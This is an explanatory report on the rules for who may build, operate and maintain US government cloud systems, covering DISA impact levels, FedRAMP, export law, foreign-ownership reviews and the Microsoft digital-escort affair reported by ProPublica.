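# Who May Build, Run and Maintain Government Cloud Systems, and How the Rules Extend to Frontier AI

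## What is a government cloud, and why does it matter who works on it?

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, storage and software over a network. The company that sells the service, called the cloud provider, houses and runs the machines that hold the customer's files. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell such services to the US federal government. A government cloud is a service that the provider keeps separate from its commercial one and that a government has authorised to hold its data.

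The separation comes in degrees. NIST, the US standards institute, sorts clouds in its *Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (2011) by how exclusively a customer uses the machines. Anyone who pays can use a public cloud. A private cloud serves one organisation, and a community cloud serves several that share a concern such as security. The US Defense Department will put its least sensitive data on a public cloud. For its most sensitive unclassified data, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide for providers from the department's IT agency, DISA, allows only the department's own private clouds or community clouds within the federal government.

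An agency with its own servers chooses who enters the server room. In a cloud, as NIST points out, the provider and customer share control, and the provider's employees and subcontractors do much of the wiring, patching and troubleshooting. Those people may live anywhere. Microsoft, for example, has large operations in India, China and the European Union, as the news organisation ProPublica notes. Governments have responded with rules about who these workers may be, where they may work, who may own their employer and where the equipment may come from.

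### The layers of a cloud

NIST's model has three layers. The bottom layer is the physical resources, such as power, cooling, computers, disks and network equipment. The middle layer is the software that shares those resources among customers, and the top layer is the services that customers use. The table divides these layers further to show what a single worker could do. It assumes that the worker has normal access to one layer and that no extra safeguard, such as encryption, blocks them.

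| Layer | Could read | Could change | Could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Almost nothing | Locks, cameras, cooling | The whole site |
| Hardware: servers, disks, routers | Data on a disk or a network link | Parts, and the basic software inside them | Single machines or connections |
| Software that divides machines among customers | The working memory of every customer on a machine | The walls between customers | Any customer's virtual machine |
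| Administrative layer: accounts, settings, logs, update tools | Whatever the account's permissions reach, sometimes across many customers | Permissions, settings, logs, installed software | Whole services, at many sites |
| Customer data and applications | The data itself | The data itself | One customer's application |

An electrician can cut the power to a data centre without seeing any of the data in it. Workers at higher layers of the system can see more. Encryption changes the hardware row most, because a thief can do little with a disk of scrambled data. It helps less against someone who controls the hypervisor, the program that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones, because a computer ordinarily has to unscramble data in memory before it can work on it.

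Most of the argument over staffing is about the administrative layer, because people can use it remotely. An administrator in another country can reset a password or install an update. DISA lists access by a provider's privileged users to customers' systems and data as one of the risks of shared clouds.

How much of a cloud system the provider's staff control depends on what the customer rents. NIST explains that a customer who rents machines runs its own operating system and everything above it, while the provider controls the hardware and the hypervisor. If the customer rents finished software, such as web-based e-mail, the provider runs nearly all of the system. An agency that moves from rented machines to web-based e-mail therefore puts more of its data within reach of the provider's staff, even if the provider and the data centre stay the same.

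The official definition of "access" includes more than reading information. In its advice on defence cloud contracts, GSA, the federal government's purchasing agency, reproduces a definition that covers handling information, learning what a system contains, and controlling the system's components. Under this definition, a technician who can restart a server has access even if they never open a file.

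### Building, operating and maintaining

Building a cloud means designing, coding, manufacturing or constructing it before it holds protected data. Operating it means running the live system, which includes granting access, changing settings and watching for faults. Maintaining it means repairing and updating the live system, on site or remotely.

Building, running and maintaining a system give a hostile worker different opportunities. A system under construction holds no secrets to copy, so a hostile builder has to hide something in the product and hope that testing doesn't find it. An operator works close to the live data every day. A maintainer may work on the system for only an hour, but often with unusually deep permissions, because a serious fault can be anywhere in the stack and the customer wants it fixed quickly.

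In practice, these activities overlap. A programmer who writes a fix is building, and a colleague who installs it is maintaining. The programmer's code then runs on the live system, even though the programmer never worked on that system directly. DISA addresses part of this problem by looking at what workers can do, regardless of job title or employer. Its requirements extend to maintenance subcontractors who may have access to customer information or could affect the security of the service.

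### Three harms

The rules aim at three kinds of harm, and a measure that works against one may do little about another.

The oldest risk is spying by an insider. A foreign intelligence service can place an officer in a technical job or recruit someone who already holds one. In 2025, ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers in China, supervised by American escorts, to help maintain Pentagon systems. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that an operative would see such a job as an avenue to "extremely valuable access".

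Someone can sabotage a government cloud through a software update or a hardware part. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, gave ProPublica the example of a script with a name like "fix_servers.sh" that actually does something malicious, without the escort who runs it knowing. Congress named counterfeit parts as a supply-chain risk in a 2025 provision, now a note to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, that ordered new security standards for the military's AI systems. The person who tampers with a part may work far from the cloud and may have finished the job years before anyone notices.

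Even a loyal worker can be a risk, because a state can legally compel a person or company within its power to hand over information. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces. An employer's exposure to such demands can matter as much as an employee's. To guard against seizure, DISA requires that Defense Department data stay in facilities under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States. It also tells department officials to read a provider's terms of service in case another country's law applies to data held in the United States.

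Coker, Erickson and Daum describe opportunities, which are weaker evidence than recorded thefts. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort arrangement, told ProPublica that audit logs and other controls left only minimal risk. Logs help catch a spy who copies files, but they are less useful against a malicious script that looks like a routine repair, at least until somebody works out what it did.

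### What a rule can test

Lawmakers test for a person's nationality, vetting and location, a company's ownership, and a component's origin because they can check these things, but they cannot test directly for a future spy or court order.

Nationality rules in the United States either admit only citizens or, less strictly, admit any "U.S. person". This export-law term includes permanent residents, who hold a green card and may live and work in the country indefinitely while keeping a foreign passport. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1994) settled that all permanent residents count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person* (2024), the term also covers certain protected individuals, as well as companies incorporated to do business in the United States.

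Releasing controlled technical information to a foreign person counts as exporting it, but the two main export regimes differ on which countries it is exported to. *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, explains that under the arms rules the export goes to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residence. Under the rules for commercial goods, only the most recent of these countries counts. If an engineer gave up Chinese citizenship and became Irish, releasing the information to them is an export to both China and Ireland under the arms rules, but only to Ireland under the commercial rules.

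In vetting, officials check a person's history through a background investigation, whose depth the US government grades in tiers from 1 to 5. A security clearance is a separate, later decision that the person may see classified information. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's commentary on the newest edition of the Pentagon's cloud guide, stresses that an investigation alone does not qualify someone to access a classified cloud. The person must also be a US citizen, be eligible for classified access and have a need to know the information.

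Location rules can apply to people or to data, and the two are easily confused. The DFARS's *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, covers data storage. It requires providers to keep government data in the country unless an official permits otherwise or the data is on the department's own premises. South Africa has a similar rule, but a legal commentary on Mondaq describes a difficulty with it, which is that support staff or backup systems can operate abroad even when the data is in a South African data centre.

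Ownership rules apply to firms rather than individual workers. The same 2025 defence act directs the Pentagon to consider excluding AI from companies that are based in a listed adversary country, or that such a country owns, controls or influences without adequate safeguards. Origin rules concern where parts and materials come from. Matishak, a reporter at The Record, notes that the act also gives the Pentagon about a year to list critical infrastructure that relies on parts or materials tied to a "foreign entity of concern".

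### One engineer, several answers

Take an invented engineer, Lin. She is a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, and she works in Ireland for an American cloud provider.

She qualifies under a rule that admits U.S. persons, but not under one that admits only American citizens or one that excludes citizens of China. A ban on staff working in China would not exclude her, but a requirement that staff work in the United States would. Her employer would pass an ownership test because it is American. These facts don't show whether she would pass vetting, but even if she did, she could not work on a classified cloud because she is not an American citizen. The code she writes is American if origin depends on who sells it, and Irish if it depends on where it was written.

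People in Lin's position face this problem under the 2025 defence act, which restricts access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes the ban as covering people "physically located" in certain countries, which would leave Lin free to work. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, describes the same provision as a ban on citizens of countries of concern, supervised or not, which would shut her out. ProPublica uses both versions in one article, referring to anyone "based in" China and to individuals "from" China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), drew the line by citizenship in its title. But when the DoD Office of Inspector General opened a review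 that the act required, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), its subject was contractors "located in" such countries.

Which version makes more sense depends on the harm to be prevented. If the fear is that police will visit an engineer at her desk and demand a password, location is the better test, and Lin in Ireland poses much less risk than an American colleague in Shanghai. If the fear is that her home country will pressure her from a distance, through relatives there or when she renews her passport, then her citizenship is still relevant after she has moved. Neither test would catch an American in Virginia who sells secrets for money, so vetting and logs are needed for that.

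### How a government approves a cloud service

A provider faces most of these tests when it asks for permission to sell to the government. In the United States, the civilian process is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. A provider documents its security, independent assessors examine it, and FedRAMP certifies the service. Each agency then decides whether to run its own system on the service. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, a certification is adequate support for that decision, so agencies do not each have to start from scratch.

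The scheme is in the middle of an overhaul. In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" and its old impact levels with four classes, A to D. In June, after a pilot, it opened a new route, 20x, to providers generally (*Propelling Change*, 2026). This route relies on evidence that reviewers can measure and agencies can reuse. The new rulebook binds everyone in the scheme from January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will accept the last new applications for the older route, Rev5, in which a provider typically works with a sponsoring agency, on June 11, 2027.

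The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's, and a scale of Impact Levels sets stricter ones for more sensitive data. A commercial service needs the department's provisional authorisation before it goes into use. For the levels that cover controlled but unclassified data, DISA has reviewers check the technical controls as well as where the data centres are, how the service's management tools connect to the provider's corporate network, and who runs and monitors the service. Their main concern about the staff is whether they are U.S. persons.

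## Which people may administer a US government cloud?

The U.S.-person test comes from a few pages on provider staff in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A standard clause in Pentagon cloud contracts requires companies to follow the guide, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services*.

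DISA applies the rules to anyone with access to customer data or to the systems that hold it. It reasons that a provider's employees may be able to reach the data through their duties, even though they usually have no permission to look at it. The table gives the minimum requirements in the January 2025 edition, V1R2 (version 1, release 2).

| Impact Level | Data | Who may have access | Background investigation | Administrator's login |
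|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other uncontrolled data | Anyone | Tier 1 | More than one proof of identity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | U.S. persons | Tier 2 | More than one proof of identity |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | U.S. persons | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it | A hardware token used only for the government's part of the cloud |
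| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | U.S. citizens | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if the job's impact is government-wide or worldwide | A token for the Pentagon's Secret network |

The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide from Knox Systems, which hosts other firms' software on an approved government cloud. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not secret, such as a personnel file or some technical drawings.

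DISA uses the definition of a U.S. person in the arms-export rules, and also allows U.S. nationals who are not citizens, most of whom come from American Samoa. Eligibility depends on legal status rather than location, so the rule includes an American living in Dublin but excludes an Irish colleague on a work visa in Virginia.

Cleaners and other workers with no electronic access need a Tier 2 investigation at IL4 and IL5, or Tier 3 at IL6, to move around the server rooms without an escort.

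### Why IL5 has two levels of vetting

The tiers are numbered in one sequence but cover two kinds of investigation. Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust, in which misconduct could do moderate or serious damage even though the person handles no state secrets. Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions, and officials use them to decide whether to grant a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Tier 1 is the basic check for low-risk jobs.

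To choose a tier, a provider starts with two entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls. PS-2 requires the provider to give every position a risk rating and set screening criteria to match. PS-3 requires it to screen each person before granting access, and again later. DISA wants the ratings to be equivalent to those of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency. OPM considers the job's duties, how close the supervision is, and whether misconduct could affect one agency, several, or the whole government.

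Suppose two people work on the same IL5 service. One maintains network equipment and has no access to anything customers store or run. DISA treats that job as moderate risk, with effects limited to one or a few agencies, and asks for Tier 2. The other can open a customer's database to repair it, and so could copy or alter sensitive files. DISA treats that job as high risk, with government-wide or worldwide impact, and asks for Tier 4.

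Temporary or limited permissions can reduce the number of people who need the deeper check. With "just-in-time" access, an engineer receives extra rights for one job and loses them afterwards. "Just enough" access limits an engineer's rights to what the job requires. If a provider uses either method for work on customer data, a junior administrator needs only Tier 2, as long as the supervising administrator has Tier 4.

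Basing the depth of an investigation on access to customer data is a compromise. A network engineer who can't read a customer's files may still be able to take the service down or weaken its protections. DISA's main concerns include people whose duties affect a system's security, as well as those who can reach the data. Yet IL5 reserves the deepest investigations for the people who could steal the most, so some people who could sabotage the service get a lighter one.

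IL4 has no such split, which is a little odd. OPM's policy, as DISA describes it, rates anyone with access to controlled information as high risk unless a person in a high-risk position reviews their work. The Tier 2 minimum at IL4 therefore seems to fit a supervised engineer better than one working alone. A military customer can require more than the minimum, and DISA tells customers to settle the type of investigation and its funding in their contracts with the provider.

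### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

The basic method is at least ten years old, since DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2016) had sections on rating positions and investigating provider staff. But DISA now revises its guidance much faster. Release 4 of the old guide was the first update in almost five years, according to Crowell & Moring. After DISA retired that edition, the audit firm Schellman told providers in *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024) to learn two new documents, one for providers and one for their military customers. DISA published release 2 of the providers' guide in January 2025 and release 7 in June 2026. On its website, *DoD Cloud Computing Security*, the agency calls this "Agile Policy Development" and accepts comments at any time.

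After the news about Microsoft's engineers in China, one of the 2025 revisions allowed only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the Pentagon's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. This wording is hard to reconcile with V1R2, which barred all foreign persons from IL4 and IL5. It makes sense only if some foreign engineers were still taking part in the work, and some were, under escort. It also leaves unclear whether Lin may do this work, because an official could decide that a Chinese citizen with a green card is "from" China.

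The June 30, 2026 edition (V1R7) reportedly goes much further. InfusionPoints, a consultancy, quotes it: "ALL CSP PERSONNEL ARE CONSIDERED ADMINISTRATORS who have access to the information systems." (A CSP is a cloud service provider.) InfusionPoints adds that Tier 3 is now the baseline investigation for provider staff with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6.

V1R2 as written already covered everyone with access, but a provider might have counted only the people in its privileged-access groups. InfusionPoints warns against doing so under V1R7. Developers, analysts, contractors and a supplier's on-call staff may all need Tier 3 if they have meaningful electronic access to the system.

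The new baseline also changes which investigation many of them undergo. An IL4 engineer would move from a public-trust check to a national security one, although the data is no more secret than before. At IL5, the network engineer's Tier 2 investigation would no longer be enough. This deals with part of the sabotage problem, but it also means investigating many people who will never see a customer's file.

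Treating every provider employee with access as an administrator may also prevent them from using an exception for foreign users. *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*, a page on the security-controls reference site myctrl.tools, gives the Defense Department's setting for PS-3(4), an optional citizenship check in NIST's catalogue. Under that setting, foreign users may gain access if defence policy allows it and the official responsible for the system approves, but administrators must be U.S. citizens, nationals or other U.S. persons.

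InfusionPoints agrees with the purpose of the new rules but argues for a phase-in, because providers depend on the government to carry out the investigations. Until the investigations are complete, it advises providers to list each gap in a formal remediation plan and agree interim access with the authorising official. The consultancy sells readiness reviews for V1R7, so it has a commercial reason to stress the burden. It also concedes that "access" must be interpreted for each provider's system.

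It is not certain which edition is in force. On August 27, 2026, Knox Systems still described V1R6, from December 2025, as the current release. Knox was probably out of date, because InfusionPoints gives an exact date for V1R7 and quotes from it. But Knox also dates the entry in DISA's document library to August 11, six weeks after V1R7. DISA may have issued a newer edition that day or just reposted an existing file.

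### Clearing the company as well as the employee

At IL6, the employer needs the government's approval too. A facility clearance is a decision that a company may have access to classified information, and it covers the company and its leadership as well as its premises. A provider that wants an IL6 authorisation must have a facility clearance and cleared people to manage the service, or show that it can obtain them. DISA includes top-level corporate management in this requirement. InfusionPoints doubts that every executive needs a clearance, because a company can formally exclude some of them from classified work.

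DISA adds several smaller conditions at IL6. The provider must have at least five employees with Tier 5 investigations, who can attend higher-level meetings with the government. If the cloud shares a building with more sensitive work, the cloud's staff need whatever investigation the building requires. Staff must also meet the Pentagon's training and qualification standards for cyber workers. DISA exempts commercial providers from those standards at the lower levels, because changing how a company with many other customers hires and trains would be complicated.

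A company can obtain a facility clearance only if a government body or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, normally because a contract requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, then examines the company and its key managers.

That examination includes a review for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. The agency then considers whether a foreign interest could use its position to gain access to classified information or disrupt classified contracts. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has this power, even if it has never used it.

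A foreign owner doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a seat on the board, a formal board resolution may be enough to address the foreign ownership. A foreign parent company usually has to give up much more control. Under a special security agreement, it can still be represented on the board, but the board must also include cleared American directors from outside the company, who oversee security. Under a proxy agreement, it hands most of its voting rights to cleared American citizens. The company must also report later changes in ownership, since a sale of shares can change which arrangement it needs.

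The ownership review addresses a risk that staff rules don't. A provider could employ only American citizens with Tier 5 investigations and still take orders from a parent company abroad. If the parent's government pressured the parent's directors, the American staff might receive an ordinary-looking instruction from head office without knowing that a foreign government was behind it.

### Civilian agencies choose for themselves

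FedRAMP has no general citizenship rule. It uses the same two NIST controls as the Pentagon, PS-2 and PS-3. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* lists both for Classes B, C and D of the older Rev5 route. Those classes are the former Low, Moderate and High levels, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Classes C and D also have extra screening for people who handle information that needs special protection. No class includes the citizenship check, PS-3(4).

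The neighbouring controls cover staff after they are hired. A provider must have them sign access agreements before they start, review their system access when they change roles, and cut it off when they leave. These requirements apply equally to Americans and foreigners.

An agency that wants stricter staffing rules must state them in its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. FedRAMP gives the example of an agency that will accept only U.S. citizens working in offices in the continental United States, and warns that such a condition may affect the price. The same applies to requirements for federal background investigations. Some agencies also have standing rules, such as the U.S. Department of Education's *Personnel Security Standard* (2024), which extends to outside providers and cloud services.

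Providers therefore make a commercial choice about whom to employ. InfusionPoints' *Demystifying FedRAMP Part 4* reports that FedRAMP's office confirmed that there is no overall federal citizenship requirement, but warned that foreign staff may limit a provider's market. The consultancy suggests that a provider may want several versions of its service for different customers. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon later has a good reason to hire U.S. persons from the start, even if its first civilian customer doesn't require it.

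In 2026, FedRAMP made these choices easier for agencies to see. Citing "recent events", it first proposed that providers "should" document any nationality requirements for external personnel. FedRAMP did not name the events, though the Microsoft affair is the obvious candidate. The final wording requires providers to document nationality requirements for every type of account on their platform, and to state explicitly if they have none. Providers may still employ administrators from anywhere, but agencies can check for nationality requirements before signing a contract.

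FedRAMP has become less specific about repeat screening. Its earlier rules called for a new investigation in the fifth year for high-impact public-trust jobs and Top Secret clearances, and in the tenth year for Secret clearances. Low-risk staff and most moderate-risk staff needed no reinvestigation. The proposal kept these intervals and recognised continuous vetting, in which some agencies monitor people's records continuously instead of reinvestigating them periodically. But FedRAMP's 2026 page on personnel controls gives no interval for PS-3, the screening control. An administrator could therefore go a long time without another check unless the provider or an agency requires one.

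### How export law leads to the same restriction

A provider may also exclude foreign engineers because US export law controls many of the designs and manuals that defence contractors store on cloud services. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms, and the Commerce Department handles the rules for commercial goods, including those with military uses.

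Releasing controlled information to a foreign person counts as exporting it, so even a routine repair can require a licence. For example, a storage engineer in Virginia who is an Indian citizen on a work visa might open a contractor's corrupted file to find out what went wrong. If the file contains drawings of a missile part, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company needs a licence or an exemption beforehand. The commercial rules call such a case a "deemed export" because nothing has physically left the country.

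An engineer repairing a disk generally can't tell which files on it are controlled, and the provider can't easily keep a list because customers add new files all day. It is simpler to let only U.S. persons work on any part of the service. The resulting staff list is roughly the same as under DISA's rules for IL4, because DISA took its definitions from ITAR.

The two routes still differ. Export law applies based on what the information is, so it can cover a private company's cloud that holds no government data, and it does not cover a government database that contains no controlled information. It also allows permission in individual cases. For example, the State Department can license an Indian engineer to see particular drawings, but the licence would not exempt that engineer from the U.S.-person rule at IL4.

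Both sets of rules also exempt unclassified data that the customer protects with strong end-to-end encryption, as long as no third party receives the means to decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries. A foreign engineer may then maintain disks that hold encrypted drawings. The exemption is much less useful if the provider holds the keys, or if its computers have to decrypt the drawings to work on them.

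### An engineer on call

Rafael, another invented engineer, is a Brazilian citizen with a green card who lives in Virginia and has completed a Tier 2 investigation. At three in the morning, he gets an alert that his company's storage software is failing. The company runs the same software in its commercial cloud and in separate government clouds. Real providers have similar arrangements. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Exchange Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025) lists Amazon's GovCloud at both IL4 and IL5, and Amazon's separate Secret Region at IL6.

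Rafael can log in to the IL2 system at once, because IL2 has no nationality rule and his Tier 2 investigation is more than he needs.

He can also work at IL4 under the January 2025 edition, because he is a U.S. person with the right investigation. If InfusionPoints is right about the June 2026 edition, Tier 2 is no longer enough, and he would need either Tier 3 or interim access. His employer would need to have agreed the interim access with the authorising official beforehand, because it can't be arranged during the night.

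At IL5, under the January 2025 edition, the engineer may restart the storage machines if this gives him no access to customer data. To open a customer's files, he needs Tier 4, or temporary permissions and supervision by a Tier 4 administrator, if one is available. The newer edition requires at least Tier 3 for either repair.

He can't work at IL6 under either edition, because he isn't a citizen. An American colleague could take over only with a Secret clearance, a need to know and an employer that meets the facility requirements. If a mistake could affect the whole government, the colleague would also need a Tier 5 investigation.

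If a civilian agency's system fails, the contract determines whether Rafael may work on it. One agency may accept him, while another requires citizens. A provider with hundreds of customers can't expect engineers to look this up, so it has to build each contract's rules into its access system and on-call rota. If it uses one team for both IL4 and IL5, it is simplest to vet everybody for IL5.

The access rules would not stop Rafael from finding the bug on the IL2 system, which runs the same software, and writing a fix there. A cleared colleague could then install his code at IL6.

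## What happened when foreign engineers maintained Pentagon systems under escort?

For nearly a decade, until July 2025, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, although the Pentagon's rules barred foreign persons from access. An American with a security clearance, called a "digital escort", supervised each job and entered the commands. The systems held unclassified data at IL4 and IL5, some of which directly supported military operations.

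The public learned of the escort arrangement from ProPublica. In *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, an audio account of the investigation, reporter Renee Dudley recalls that a Microsoft contact mentioned the arrangement while they were discussing another story. At first, she thought it couldn't be true.

### From a ticket to a command

ProPublica describes a typical job in five steps:

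1. A Microsoft cloud product that the Pentagon uses needs technical support.
2. An engineer in China files an online "ticket" to take on the work.
3. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
4. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, the company's conferencing software. The engineer may briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault.
5. The engineer sends the commands, and the escort pastes them into the federal system.

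Escorts could see each command before it ran, but often couldn't tell what it would do. One escort told ProPublica that an engineer could supply an update that let an outsider into the network. The escort was sure somebody would catch this eventually, but not before it did damage.

This escort worked for Insight Global, a staffing company, and said the company's team of roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. Even at 200 a month, that would be 2,400 a year. The total was probably higher, because ProPublica identified at least one other supplier of escorts, ASM Research.

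Insight Global advertised the escort job in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The company says it assesses applicants' technical abilities and trains those it hires. Its escort replied that no training could cover the range of work, because each ticket might concern a different part of the cloud.

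### Why Microsoft chose escorts

Microsoft wanted to sell cloud services to the Pentagon, but many of its engineers were foreigners working abroad. Indy Crowley, a senior programme manager who had to reassure federal officials, told ProPublica that defence officials asked who would be "behind the curtain" and suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley considered this unworkable because the extra labour costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government, and he described using escorts as "the path of least resistance".

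Crowley also told FedRAMP's leaders that Microsoft's global workforce added very little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official to say who had written the code in products from other suppliers, such as IBM. The official couldn't be certain that only US citizens had worked on it, and Crowley argued that the government should treat the cloud the same way. His comparison overlooks that a customer can test a finished product before using it, while a maintenance command entered into a live system takes effect at once.

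Some people involved objected from the start. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy recalls telling Crowley and Tom Keane, who then ran the company's Azure cloud business, that the plan was too risky. The former employee says both dismissed the concern, but Crowley doesn't remember the discussion. A project manager who helped recruit the first escorts in about 2016 doubted that the pay would attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

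Other providers' statements cast some doubt on Crowley's argument about cost. Google told ProPublica that it has no escort programme, and that the people who support its sensitive systems meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If so, a large provider can manage without escorts, though Google did not say what this costs or how large its government business is compared with Microsoft's. Amazon and Oracle said only that they don't use support staff in China for federal customers, and did not say whether they use engineers in other foreign countries.

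### Would an escort notice?

In its defence, Microsoft says its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and it told ProPublica that escorts were only one of several safeguards. An employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and automated tools checked code for vulnerabilities. Matthew Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said an escort provides "a recording and a witness". An escort who became suspicious would end the session and file a report.

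Erickson said the escorts were there mainly to keep engineers from seeing passwords, personal information and customer data. An escort who isn't a programmer can do much of that by controlling what appears on the shared screen. Sabotage is harder to prevent because the escort has to understand the commands. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, said the arrangement paired someone the Pentagon couldn't trust with someone who was "not really capable".

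How well Lockbox made up for this depends on what the reviewer saw. A skilled reviewer who read the exact commands could have caught things the escort missed, but not one who only approved the request for a session. Microsoft declined to explain the process in detail, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to what happened.

People involved told ProPublica that the foreign engineers also saw detailed information about the federal cloud, of a kind that hackers could exploit. This weakens Microsoft's claim about access. Under the broad definition of access used for defence cloud contracts, an engineer who studies a system's logs and then dictates a change to its firewall has access, even if someone else types it in.

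Erickson saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries and had no reason to suspect anyone because of their origin. That may be fair to the engineers as individuals, but China's security forces could demand help even from an honest engineer. The threat from China was also well known when Microsoft was developing the arrangement. Around that time, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for security clearances. The hackers had started by hacking a government contractor.

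### A rule for repairs in a locked room

The practice of escorting maintenance staff predates cloud computing. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers such staff in a rule called MA-5, and the guidance that ProPublica quotes deals with repairers who lack the necessary clearance or are not US citizens. They must be escorted and supervised by someone from the organisation who is fully cleared, authorised for access and "technically qualified". NIST's aim was to deny the repairers "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information.

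Escorting works reasonably well in a restricted office. Suppose a technician without a clearance comes to replace a broken network switch. The escort can check the technician's bag, cover nearby screens, watch which cabinet the technician opens and make sure that nothing leaves the room. The escort needs to know what a switch looks like and where the cables should go. The technician's access ends when the technician leaves.

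An escort can see much less of a remote repair than of one done in person. The engineer works through text commands, and one script can change settings on many machines within seconds, with results that may not be visible until much later. The escort can learn little about the script by watching the engineer on a call, so the escort has to read it and know the system well enough to judge it.

Microsoft's arrangement also changed who did the work. In an office, the cleared employee watches the visitor make the repair, but on Teams the cleared employee made it on the foreign engineer's instructions. A harmful command would therefore have reached the computer as one from an authorised American.

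The rule's requirement that escorts be technically qualified therefore matters more in remote work, but Microsoft's arrangement met it less well than the rule's other requirements. Erickson called the escorts "somewhat technically proficient" and said that only the people who work on a cloud service know enough to fix it. Few people with that knowledge would take an escort's job at $18 an hour.

### What Microsoft told the government

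Microsoft has maintained that it disclosed the escorts in its security documents and that the government approved them. Both statements appear to be true, but they leave out a lot. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who ask for access.

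Microsoft did not explain that the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad, and the plan does not mention China. Microsoft also did not disclose that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. An official who knew that the Pentagon barred foreign persons might reasonably have assumed that the unscreened staff were Americans waiting for their background checks. DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said that officials had failed to ask Microsoft the "perfect question", but also that the company should admit it was wrong.

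An outside assessor is supposed to help officials find such gaps. Microsoft hired and paid its assessor, Kratos, as the government's process requires. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee alleged that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted; Kratos "vehemently denies" this. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign.

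Officials sometimes approved Microsoft's services even when they knew the security documentation was poor. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* reports on GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. In late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers found they lacked the documentation to judge its security with any confidence. FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it.

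DISA had also received a direct warning about the escorts. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people connected to Insight Global, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts in 2025, a DISA spokesperson at first couldn't find anyone at the agency who had heard of them. The agency later confirmed that it used them in "select unclassified environments" and repeated Microsoft's statement that the supervised experts had no hands-on access.

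### The same practice at civilian agencies

Microsoft used a similar arrangement for its Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive but unclassified data for civilian agencies. ProPublica found that engineers in China and elsewhere had helped maintain systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, for example, has used this cloud in criminal and civil investigations.

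FedRAMP, by contrast, has no general citizenship rule, so Microsoft was not working around one here, although an individual agency could have set its own conditions. The risk of spying was still much the same. Harry Coker, the former intelligence official, told ProPublica that a foreign service could use what it learned from these systems to "swim upstream" to more sensitive ones.

In July 2025, just after making changes for the Pentagon, Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" for civilian customers. This suggested that it would stop using engineers in China for those customers too, but Microsoft did not describe the steps or say whether engineers in other countries would replace those in China.

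### What the investigations have found

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer working under escort stole data from a US government cloud or damaged one. The Pentagon has looked into this several times but has released very little.

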